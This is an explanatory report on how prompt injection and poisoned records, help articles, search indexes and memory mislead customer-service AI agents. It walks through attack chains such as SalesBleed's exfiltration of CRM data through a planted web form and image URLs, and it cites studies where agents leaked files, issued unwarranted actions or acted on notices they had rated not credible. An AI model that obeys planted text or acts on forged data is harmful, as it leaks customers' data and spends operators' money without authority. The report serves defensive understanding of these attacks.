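# How Prompt Injection and Poisoned Data Lead Customer-Facing AI Agents to Take Harmful Actions

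## How a customer-facing agent reads, decides and acts

A customer-facing AI agent is a program that answers a company's customers and can act on their requests. It is built around a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. The company's software runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The operator is the company that deploys the agent, writes its instructions and sets its permissions.

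For years, support chatbots gave scripted answers and passed requests to move money or change account data to a person. In *When AI Agents Take Actions*, Willing (2026) describes companies now connecting agents directly to the systems behind the chat window, so that they can issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords. An agent with a faulty copy of the returns policy may therefore issue a refund it shouldn't, where a chatbot would only have given a wrong answer.

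Some automated support systems are workflows rather than agents in this sense. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agents at the financial company Nubank, distinguishes the two. In a workflow, the developer fixes the order of the steps in advance, and a language model may handle some of them. In an agent, the model picks each step after reading the result of the previous one. Nubank's systems are agents, with some mandatory compliance checks added.

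### The agent loop

A language model cannot issue a refund by itself. It can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a structured request: the name of a tool and the values to use with it. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer guide for the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." For the tools that an operator builds itself, the loop goes as follows:

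1. The operator's software sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a message, with one or more tool requests, or with both.
3. If there are tool requests, the software runs them and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The software sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

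The model chooses a tool by its name, description and list of inputs, without access to the code behind it. An ambiguous description leads the model to call a tool at the wrong time or with the wrong values, so Gupta and colleagues treat tool descriptions as part of the agent's instructions. They also trim what the tools return, because a raw database response can contain dozens of irrelevant internal fields that the model might act on.

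### What the model reads, and who wrote it

The context is all the text the model receives before it decides. Suppose an ordinary online shop has a refund agent with six tools, which let it read tickets, look up orders, search help articles, issue refunds, change the email address on an account and send messages. (Gupta and colleagues put the usual range for support agents at 5 to 15 tools.) Several people write the text that ends up in the agent's context.

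| Part of the context | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Instructions on role, rules and tone | The operator |
| Tool names and descriptions | The operator, or the vendor of the agent software |
| Tickets and replies | The customer, including anything the customer pastes or forwards |
| Order records | The shop's systems and staff; the customer, for fields such as a delivery note |
| Help articles | Staff, sometimes copying from a manufacturer |
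| Tracking updates and payment results | Outside parties, such as a courier or a payment company |
| Earlier replies, tool requests and notes | The model itself |

An outside party here is anyone other than the operator, its staff and the customer in the conversation. For example, a courier who types a note on a failed delivery has probably never heard of the refund agent, but the agent can still read the note.

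The operator's instructions are usually plain prose, as in the simulated shop that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses to test service agents. The shop has 500 users, 1,000 orders, seven tools that change the database and eight that do not. Its written policy, which also appears in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. Before any action that updates the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may help only one customer per conversation, and it should transfer the customer to a human only when the request is outside what it can do.

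Most of the remaining text arrives through retrieval, the step in which software finds records or passages and adds them to the context. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) studies a working support bot and distinguishes two kinds of retrieval tool ("operator" in the title means a human support worker). Customer-record tools read the company's data on the person in the current chat, such as the status of an application or a payment. Knowledge-base tools search documents that all conversations share. A mistake in a help article can therefore affect everyone who asks about that topic, while a mistake in one order record affects one customer.

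An agent can look up an order by its number, but searching help articles takes more steps. The deployed system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) searches its stored questions and answers twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning. It merges the two ranked lists with a formula that favors entries near the top of either, and then another model compares each candidate with the customer's question and reorders them. These steps score how well an entry fits the question but don't check whether it is true, and the paper notes that stored answers may lag behind changes in the company's policies.

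The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of text, although the screen shows separate messages from separate people. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a course page from a company that distributes open models, illustrates this with a customer asking about an order. The software joins the operator's instructions, the customer's messages and the model's earlier replies into one string. The model has no memory of the conversation between steps, so it rereads the whole string each time. Special markers show where each turn starts and whose it is, but as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words). Tool results go into the same sequence. Anthropic's interface places them in a message with the user's role, inside blocks that identify them as tool results.

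Developers train models to give some of this text more weight. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes three parties the model serves: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's Chain of Command gives each instruction an authority level so that its models can settle conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. These rankings are learned behavior, and a model can apply them badly. Nothing in the sequence itself stops a sentence in a help article from influencing the decision as much as a sentence from the operator.

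### One refund, from ticket to payment

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a $54 water bottle from order 1009 arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The shop's software starts the loop with the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and a notice of a new ticket. The model requests the ticket. The software fetches it, and the customer's words enter the context as a tool result. On its next pass, the model requests the order. The database returns the items, price, delivery date, card and customer account. The account matches the one behind the ticket. The model then searches the help articles for the rules on damaged goods and finds a passage that allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

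The operator's instructions require confirmation, so the model sends a message that states the amount and the card and asks the customer to agree. The loop then stops. When the customer answers yes, the software adds the reply to the conversation and restarts the loop. The model then requests the refund tool with the order number, amount and reason. The shop's code checks that the order exists and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. It passes the refund to the payment company, which returns $54 to the card. After the tool result reports success, the model sends a short closing message and the loop ends. No employee looked at the refund, which took six tool calls and eight passes through the model.

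Only the two checks in the shop's code would have held whatever the model had read. The 30-day limit and the confirmation rule were just sentences in the context, and the only evidence of the crack was the customer's word. Yao and colleagues split the rules of their simulated shop and airline in a similar way. If an agent tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, the code returns an error. But the agent has to read the policy to work out how many bags an airline passenger must pay for, and then fill in the number. The agent is also responsible for getting a yes from the customer. They acknowledge that an agent could skip the question, issue the return and still leave the database in the state that their grading counts as correct.

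Commercial tools divide the work similarly. Salesforce's *Verify Customers with Hybrid Reasoning*, a training exercise for Agentforce, has developers build an agent much like the imaginary shop's. Its refund tool will not run without an amount, a reason and a verified contact. The basic instructions for when to use the tool are only to process a refund "when appropriate." The next exercise adds stricter rules for verifying the customer, but the model still largely decides what is appropriate.

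### What deployed agents may do in 2026

The refund agent's powers are modest by current standards. Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, has ready-made connections to the shop platform Shopify and the payment company Stripe. Sher's *Use Data connector templates* lists the actions an operator can choose to switch on. Through Shopify, Fin can cancel an order, change its email or shipping address, refund items or shipping, and issue gift cards. Through Stripe, it can refund a charge in full or in part, move a customer to a different plan, and cancel a subscription immediately.

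Gorgias sells a similar agent to online shops. Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions* explains that the agent can cancel an order that has not shipped and refund the full amount. It can also send a free replacement when an order is lost or damaged, including when the shopper simply reports the damage in the chat. Once a shop has connected Gorgias to its Shopify store, the agent "already has permission to access customer data" and can use these actions to change orders.

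Both companies provide checks, though the operator can often leave them out. Most of the Fin templates that change something tell the agent to explain the consequences and wait for the customer to agree. The Shopify templates for canceling an order, updating an order and creating a refund have no such step, and Sher advises operators to add one. According to Gorgias' *Create an action for AI Agent*, Gorgias turns on customer confirmation automatically for irreversible actions such as cancellations, but an operator can turn it off after acknowledging a warning. Operators can also set optional conditions, such as allowing an address change only if the order has not shipped. For actions that run automatically, the agent decides whether an action fits the request mainly from the action's name and description.

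A customer's approval is useful only if it comes from the right customer, so identity checks matter a lot. Fin's order lookup refuses an order number that belongs to someone else, but only if the operator has turned on identity verification and protected the email field. Otherwise, Sher warns, a customer could change the email address in the chat window and see another person's orders or bills. Fin's *Stripe integration* requires customers to authenticate before live use. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) tells developers and administrators that data on Salesforce's platform is closed by default and that opening it up is their responsibility, especially on sites where visitors do not log in.

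Outside retail, agents have similar powers over accounts. Nubank's action tools can reissue a card or adjust a payment plan. Meta (2026) announced in March that its AI support assistant could reset passwords, update profile settings and manage privacy settings on Facebook, with Instagram to follow.

All of these agents act on text that many people can write, and some of it will be false. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 current models as agents for employees in a simulated company. In one task, an employee asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to check two chat channels for updates first. The ticket system lists the ticket as solved and its history shows no reopening, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels claiming that it was reopened. Sixteen of the 19 models reported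 the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. A colleague who confused two tickets could have written much the same messages.

Other false or misleading text comes from people who want something. It may be a customer's comment that claims a credit the company never approved. It may also be a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. Attackers have already hijacked thousands of Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI chatbot, and Meta was notifying the affected users in June 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). The shop needs to know what its refund agent will do when one piece of the text it reads is wrong or hostile, and whether the shop is any safer when the author meant no harm.

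## Prompt injection as data taken for an instruction

A piece of text is a prompt injection if the model follows it as an instruction and its author had no authority to give one. Suppose a shopper returns one jacket from an order of three. In the box for the reason, the shopper writes that whoever processes the return must refund the other two as well. A human clerk would probably find this odd and refund one jacket. If the refund agent reads the same words in the order record and refunds all three, the shopper has carried out a prompt injection. The shop's code would let the payment through, because the total is no more than the shopper paid.

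Under this definition, planted text that the model ignores is only an attempted injection. The writer's intent does not matter, so a person who has never heard of the agent could cause an injection by accident.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C attributes the fault to software in which developers put their instructions and text from outsiders into one prompt, then rely on the output as though the model had kept the two apart. Describing the problem this way helps settle who should deal with it. Judging whether a particular sentence in a ticket or record is an injection also requires knowing who wrote it and what that person is authorized to decide.

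### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, for example in a chat or a support ticket. It is indirect when it sits in other material that the agent reads, such as an order record, a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. Customers can also unknowingly pass an indirect injection to an agent by forwarding an email or pasting text from a website.

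In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the direct form to OpenAI as "command injection." The programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September and popularized the term, although a Twitter user had used the phrase in May. In one early example, a model was told to translate any text it received into French. When the text included an order to write something else, the model followed that order instead. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and reported successful attacks on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

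People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison has argued for distinguishing them. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break rules that its developer trained into it, for example by presenting a request for dangerous information as part of a role-play. Prompt injection targets the application built on the model. Refunding a jacket breaks none of the model's own rules, and the shop deployed the agent to issue refunds, but this shopper had no right to decide on this refund. A model that refused every dangerous request might still refund all three jackets. An attacker can also combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a record that the agent will read.

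### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send instructions to many databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box for an order number, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL instruction. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change what the instruction does, and the database might return everyone's orders.

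Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterized queries. The program sends the database an instruction containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The instruction is already complete when the database fills in the value, so the value cannot alter it. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

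David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, which enforces the difference between how a database engine handles instructions and how it handles data. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The shop's refund rules and the shopper's remark about the jackets are both part of that text, so both can affect the prediction. The markers between turns don't change this, since they are tokens too.

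Developers can train a model to put its instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction, label the data, or run a detector for suspicious text. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. They can make attacks harder, but he writes that "there's a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He warns that companies now adding generative AI to most of their applications could see a similar wave of breaches.

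This argument about guarantees is convincing, but the shop can't use it to work out how often a well-trained model will fail, which has to be measured.

Support agents also differ from databases in purpose. A database never needs to execute the value in an order-number field as a command, so developers lose nothing by preventing this, whereas a support agent exists to act on what customers write. Even if a future model could label every sentence in its context, without error, as coming from the operator, the customer or someone else, it would still have to work out which of the customer's sentences to act on.

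David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy." In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges gets to use its own privileges on their behalf. The shopper cannot issue refunds, so they work through the refund agent, which can. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

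### Permission to publish and authority to direct

The deputy comparison shifts the focus from the text to the people behind it. The owner of a web page may decide what to publish on the page, but this doesn't give them the right to decide what a visitor's agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that a company's permission to publish content about its own products "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent."

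The personal assistants in their experiments make recommendations and don't provide customer support, but the mismatch is the same. A seller controls only the text that accompanies its own product. It can't see the user's private information, change the published facts about any product, or alter the agent's instructions and tools. The researchers planted general directions in that text to keep the product at the center of the comparison, connect it to the user's needs and offer follow-up help with it. The agent, which has access to the user's information, fills in the personal details itself.

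The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and had six models play the users in three software environments. In all 18 combinations of user model and environment, the simulated users chose the seller's product more often than when the accompanying text was neutral. The average increase was 77 percentage points in one environment, 47 in another and 34 in the third. Real customers may be harder to sway than simulated ones.

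This worked without the agent having to lie or exceed its permissions. The product always met the user's core requirements, although in a third of the test cases it was lower in quality and cost more than the alternatives. A filter for false claims or forbidden actions could therefore miss the problem, which was that the seller, rather than the user, had set the aim of the recommendation.

A courier may tell the shop that a parcel came back, and a manufacturer may explain how to wash a bottle, but neither may decide that a customer gets a refund. David C relays a design rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, while the refund agent was processing a courier's note, it could do only what the shop would let a courier do.

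### SalesBleed: from a public form to a data leak

Salesforce sells software for customer relationship management (CRM), which holds a company's records on its customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets companies run AI agents on those records. On September 24, 2026, the security researchers at Zenity Labs published a set of weaknesses in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, and Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report, describe how the main attack worked:

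1. The attacker fills in a company's public inquiry form and includes instructions for an AI agent. The form uses Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature, and the attacker needs no account.
2. Salesforce stores the inquiry as a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. The record can sit unnoticed for a long time.
3. An employee asks Agentforce to process the lead. The agent reads the planted instructions and follows them as part of the employee's task.
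4. The agent looks up other records, including customer accounts, using permissions that it already has.
5. The agent writes the data into the web address of an image and puts the image in its reply. To load the image, the employee's browser contacts the attacker's server, and the data goes with the request.

The employee does not have to click anything. In the demonstration, the researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to the Zenity report, which Poireault quotes, the planted text "could have asked for anything" that the agent's record-search tool could reach.

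Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature was already meant to prevent the last step by blocking links and images from domains that a company has not approved, but it mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences. Antipov adds that Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already left.

Zenity found two more problems where Agentforce connected to Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches linked pages to preview them, so a link in a message could leak data in the same way as the image. Agentforce could also reply in Slack conversations without asking the user to confirm or clearly showing who had triggered the message. An outsider could therefore use a planted lead to send phishing messages to a company's staff through the company's own agent. The lead also stayed in the database, so its instructions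 could take effect each time someone asked about it.

Zenity reported all this to Salesforce on June 1. Poireault dates the Trusted URLs fix to August 18, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed it a day later. By August 20, Slack messages showed who had initiated them. By September 21, Zenity had confirmed the last fix, which requires the user's approval before Agentforce posts. 三村 (2026) notes in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the published attack no longer works and that public sources show no criminal use of it.

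All of these fixes take effect after the model has read the record. They either block a route for data to leave or require a person to approve an action. None of them stops a model from following instructions it finds in a lead, and 三村 makes the same point about Trusted URLs.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed an earlier attack, ForcedLeak, that used the same Web-to-Lead form (The Hacker News, 2025). The data left through a domain on Salesforce's approved list whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it for about $5. Salesforce took the domain back and began to enforce its list of trusted addresses for agents. A company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes the patches as a way to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce acknowledged in its own alert that this control is limited,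 since it protects data "after a successful prompt injection." SalesBleed got around the control a year later.

Between those two findings, Capsule Security found that attackers could plant instructions through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio and extract company data, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Both companies issued patches. In about a year, three research teams had thus found attacks that worked through public forms, on the products of two large vendors. Zenity's researchers expect any agent to be vulnerable in the same way if it reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and can reach sensitive data. That combination depends on the agent's tools as well as on what it reads.

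SalesBleed clearly fits the definition, because a company's public form invites strangers to give their names and say what they want to buy, not to search its customer accounts. But the agent was right to act on part of what the stranger wrote, since a salesperson needs the lead's contact details and may well want to call back as requested.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

Not every instruction in a customer's message or a stored document is an injection. Customer service consists largely of doing what customers ask in the way that documents prescribe, so most of it would stop if the operator had the agent ignore all such instructions.

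A customer might write in a support ticket that an order should go to a new address. The software fetches the ticket through a tool, so the ticket is data, but it also contains an instruction that the agent should normally follow, because customers may choose where their own orders go. The same instruction can also come from someone who has no right to redirect the order.

| Where the agent reads "send this order to the new address" | What the author may decide | What it is if the agent complies |
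|---|---|---|
| A ticket from the verified buyer, before the order ships | Where the parcel goes | Ordinary service |
| A ticket from a stranger who knows the order number | Nothing about this order | Direct injection |
| A stranger's email, which the buyer forwards with a question | Nothing about this order | Indirect injection |
| A courier's note in the tracking record | How to describe the delivery attempt | Indirect injection, even if the courier meant well |

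When an agent complies with a stranger posing as the buyer, one could equally call it a failed identity check. The courier's note is less clear-cut, because the buyer may have met the courier at the door and asked for the change. In that case, the courier is passing on a decision the buyer was entitled to make. The agent can't tell from the note whether this happened, but it can ask the buyer.

Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* for August 2025 that its Agentforce agents will ask a person to confirm before they update a customer's contact details, cancel an order, set a new delivery time or reset a password. Salesforce says this is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and it recommends that companies also require confirmation for any sensitive actions they build themselves. When the real buyer confirms a new address, the change has the authority that a courier's note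 lacked, however the note was worded, but confirmation doesn't help if the person who gives it is the impostor.

Even a verified customer can decide only some things. A customer may ask for a refund 45 days after delivery, and the agent should read the request and answer it. But the shop decides whether to pay, and it set a limit of 30 days. If the model pays because the customer wrote that it must, the customer has made a decision that belonged to the shop, as the shopper with the three jackets did.

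Help articles raise a different difficulty, because the operator wants the agent to follow them. The shop's article on damaged goods might list these steps: ask for a photo, check the delivery date, and refund in full if 30 days have not passed. The agent retrieves the article by searching, just as it would a tracking note, but support staff wrote it, and the shop has given them the job of deciding how to handle damaged goods. A filter that removed every instruction from retrieved text would also remove the shop's own procedures.

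Staff can't pass on more authority than they have. Suppose an employee copies a passage about warranties from a manufacturer's website, and the passage tells retailers to send the manufacturer each buyer's name and home address. Pasting it in doesn't establish whether the shop has agreed to share this data. An agent that follows the instruction discloses personal data at the request of a company with no authority over the shop's customers, even though nobody has attacked anything. By contrast, if the employee in charge of the returns policy mistypes 30 days as 90, the shop may lose just as much money, but the mistake is not an injection because that employee had authority over the policy.

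The hardest of these cases comes from software development. Most software projects include a README, a file that explains how to install and use the program. When a developer asks a coding agent to install a project, the agent has to read this file and carry out its steps. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker adds a step that sends the developer's private files to someone else. The attacker might publish their own project, or propose an edit to a popular one and hope its reviewers miss the added step.

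The researchers built a test set from 500 real README files. They phrased the planted step as a command, a helpful suggestion, a request from a teammate or company policy, and placed it in the README itself or in documents up to five links away. Under some conditions, a commercially deployed agent sent the files out in as many as 85% of attempts. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions. The researchers also tried 12 rule-based defenses and 6 that used language models, and neither kind could detect the attacks reliably without too many false alarms.

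These failures make sense if the wording of a step often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Honest guides also tell the reader to download a script, upload a file or email a colleague. Kao and colleagues trace the problem to agents' inability to distinguish harmless intent from hostile intent. But intent is hard to judge from a page of instructions, as their own participants found, and it may be easier to ask what the developer has authorized the guide's author to decide. A developer who requests an installation lets the guide's author choose which packages to install and which settings to use. That permission doesn't cover the developer's personal files, however reasonable an instruction about them sounds. Approval by the project's reviewers doesn't change this, because they have no authority over other people's files.

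Some steps fall in between, such as a guide's instruction to send usage statistics to the project's developers. Some users would accept this and others would not, and someone who just wanted the program installed has probably never thought about it. Whether such a step fits the definition depends on what the user decides, so the agent ought to ask.

An injection differs from a service request in its author's authority, not its grammar. The buyer's new address, the steps in the help article and the commands in a legitimate README are all instructions, and an agent should follow them. A planted suggestion can be an injection even if it contains no command. Attackers can also write that their text is company policy, but that doesn't prove where it came from. An agent often can't tell from the words alone who wrote them or what that person is authorized to decide. The shop's own systems are a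 better source for some of this information, such as which account opened a ticket and which employee last edited an article.

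## Poisoned data sources that mislead without giving orders

An agent can follow all of its instructions and still do harm if the facts it works from are false. Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund an $80 backpack and says it is on its way back. The shop's rule is to refund a return once the warehouse has received it. The refund agent finds "return received" in the order record and refunds the $80. But someone forged that entry, and the warehouse never received the backpack.

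The refund followed the shop's rules but was based on false information. The agent did the task the shop gave it, and the entry contained no instruction for it to refuse. The order record is a poisoned data source, a record, document, memory or tool description that someone has deliberately altered to change what an agent does. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which looks at agents that analyze company data, calls these "mislead" attacks because the agent behaves normally but returns a wrong result.

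### Text that passes for a trusted record

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one such attack. It divides what the model reads into instructions, I, trusted data, D_T, and untrusted data, D_U. Trusted data is what the agent's tools produce by their own logic, and untrusted data is what outsiders can control. In an email, for example, the sender's address is trusted and the body is not. In the shop's order record, the warehouse's return status belongs to D_T and the customer's comments belong to D_U.

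The attacker can add text, D_A, only to the untrusted data. If ‖ means "with this text added" and ≈ means "gives almost the same output as," the contrast with instruction injection looks like this:

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))
- Data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The attacker writes in the same place in both instruction injection and data injection. In instruction injection, the model treats the text as part of its instructions and the agent switches to the attacker's task, whereas in data injection the model treats the text as trusted data and the agent continues its own task using information the attacker supplied. For example, a customer might type a comment that the model treats as the warehouse's entry.

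Choi and colleagues count data injection as a type of indirect prompt injection. But if prompt injection means text that the model follows as an instruction, data injection is a separate attack.

The attack is possible because records reach the model as text, with labels and punctuation marking where each field starts and ends. If a free-text field contains something laid out like another record, the model may read it as one. SQL injection needs exact syntax, but a rough imitation of a record can be enough for this attack because the model doesn't parse the layout by fixed rules.

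Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own. They gave each model tool results, such as emails, calendar events and comments on software projects, then asked questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data. When the tool results were in JSON, a common format for records, the success rate ranged from 31.3% for the most resistant model to 43.3% for the least. On simplified web pages, it ranged from 33.3% to 100%.

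The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 as an agent on 96 tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel systems. They tested 108 data injections and 935 instruction injections, the latter from an existing test set. Without added defenses, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. With the various defenses added, success rates ranged from 0.0% to 0.7% for instruction injections and reached as high as 50.0% for data injections. One filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. Another defense compared the agent's actions with the user's request, which helped little because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. Only one strict configuration, which tracked where data came from, stopped every data injection, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

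The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much harder it is to defend against false data than against injected instructions. Developers have had years to train models against injected instructions, and these instruction attacks were already public, whereas the data injections were new.

Some commercial products were vulnerable too. In one attack, a user asks a web agent to summarize a product's reviews, and a crafted review leads the agent to mistake the "Buy Now" button for one that loads more reviews and click it. Choi and colleagues confirmed the weakness in three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which asked the user to approve the click but did not say what it would click.

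### When the record itself is false

Choi and colleagues assume that the agent's tools and the services behind them are trustworthy, so the only error is the model's misreading. But the backpack refund may involve no misreading. If a thief logs in with a warehouse employee's password and marks the backpack as received, the false entry really is part of D_T, and a model that read every field correctly would still issue the refund. To catch the error, the shop would have to check something outside the record, such as the courier's delivery scan or the warehouse shelf.

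The customer could also write in a comment that the warehouse has the backpack. The model may recognize this as a customer's claim and accept it anyway. Choi and colleagues also distinguish data injection from such a claim, and give the example of hidden text in a résumé that describes made-up experience to sway an automated screener.

Models that refuse a blatant order often accept a false statement. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn business documents into records such as safety summaries and customs forms, with attack text placed either in the document or at the end of the prompt. With a Claude Sonnet model, text telling it to override its instructions never succeeded, but text that falsified information succeeded in 45% of trials. For GPT-4o, an older model, the rates were 30% and 100%. Some of the falsifying text was itself a request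 to correct a figure, so the two kinds of attack differed in plausibility as much as in whether they gave orders.

A model may act on a document even after rating it as not credible. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale before a user asked it to act on the notice. Models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases where they had rated the notice 3 or lower, depending on the model. Without the rating step, which a deployed agent would usually lack, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points.

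The user's request accounts for some of this. When the researchers removed the request, the models acted less often on both false and genuine notices. But a refund agent nearly always has a customer asking it to act, sometimes based on a document the customer supplied.

### How far a false entry spreads

The damage from a false entry depends on who can put it there, how long it stays and how many customers' conversations it enters.

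| Source | Who can write there | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | Staff, couriers and the customer, each in certain fields; anyone with a stolen staff login | Until someone corrects it | Usually one customer |
| Help article | Staff; outsiders whose text the shop imports | Until someone edits or removes it | Everyone who asks about the topic |
| Agent's memory | The agent, based on anything it has read | Until the software overwrites or deletes it | One customer, or all of them if they share a memory |
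| Tool description | The operator or the tool's vendor | Until someone reviews it | Everyone the agent serves, possibly at many companies |

The shop could narrow the second column by restricting who edits its articles, but it has less control over text from outside. If a search index includes product reviews or forum posts, the public can add text to it too.

### Help articles and search indexes

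Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines document search with a language model. The best-known early attack on it is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, who added five passages to the document collection for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. According to *TRIS* (2026), each passage had one part that made the search select it and another that produced the false answer, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

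*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a false passage can outrank a true one because search scores how well a passage fits the question, not whether it is true. The attacker also doesn't need to predict the exact question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that a search system places reworded versions of a question close together, so one planted passage can turn up for many of them.

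The PoisonedRAG test favored the attacker. Korn (2026) notes in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the attacker's five could fill the whole context. Later attacks use a single passage that has to compete with legitimate ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents its passage as an update to existing knowledge and includes no direct instruction. In the shop's help center, this could be an article saying that damaged items no longer need a photo.

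Korn tested an attack that adds a single false passage to a collection of Wikipedia passages, using GPT-5-mini and 921 factual questions. The false passage claimed that older sources were out of date. A system that searched once and then answered gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could search again and look for confirmation, and 24.4% for the most resistant system, which typically worked through about 2,600 related passages. These systems only answered questions and took no actions.

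### Stored memory

Some agents save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

1. Something the agent reads tells it to save a piece of information.
2. The operator's instructions tell the agent to save anything useful, and the agent decides what qualifies.
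3. The software has the agent summarize a conversation that has grown too long or has ended.
4. The agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure for next time.

Only the first requires an order from the attacker. A document can describe a false procedure as routine, and the agent may save it because it looks useful. An attacker can also plant a false precedent, an invented record of an earlier task. For example, the refund agent might save a note saying that support once refunded a backpack before it arrived, and then treat the next customer the same way.

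Dash and colleagues planted false facts and false precedents in the files, emails and web pages of two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the same model. OpenClaw saved false facts to memory in 8% of attempts and false precedents in 32%, compared with 65% and 73% for Hermes. Once saved, a false fact affected a later session 6% of the time in OpenClaw and 42% in Hermes. Hermes loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent chooses to. Multiplied together, the rates for false facts imply that a planted one changed later behavior in about 0.5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

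Filters for prompt injection offer limited help. Dash and colleagues tested four of them as supplied. The best caught 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but 43% of attacks that looked like ordinary content.

A false memory can also go unused for some time. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant invented facts about a user in an assistant's memory, and these could resurface in several later conversations. With GPT-5.5, the assistant saved the invented facts up to 99.8% of the time.

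How long the effect lasts varies with the design of the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting one written order in an early session and then giving the agent further tasks for up to 60 sessions. In four systems, the order's effect faded as sessions passed. In the fifth, which keeps part of its memory in view at all times, the rate at which the agent carried out the order stayed at about 15% of later tasks. Because the planted text was an order, these results are only indirect evidence about false facts.

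The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The system with the steady 15% showed no effect. In the most vulnerable system, the agent carried out the order in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the runs. Yang and colleagues also found that the text spread within memory, because an agent that acted on it could save a new note about what it had done. Deleting the original entry might therefore not be enough.

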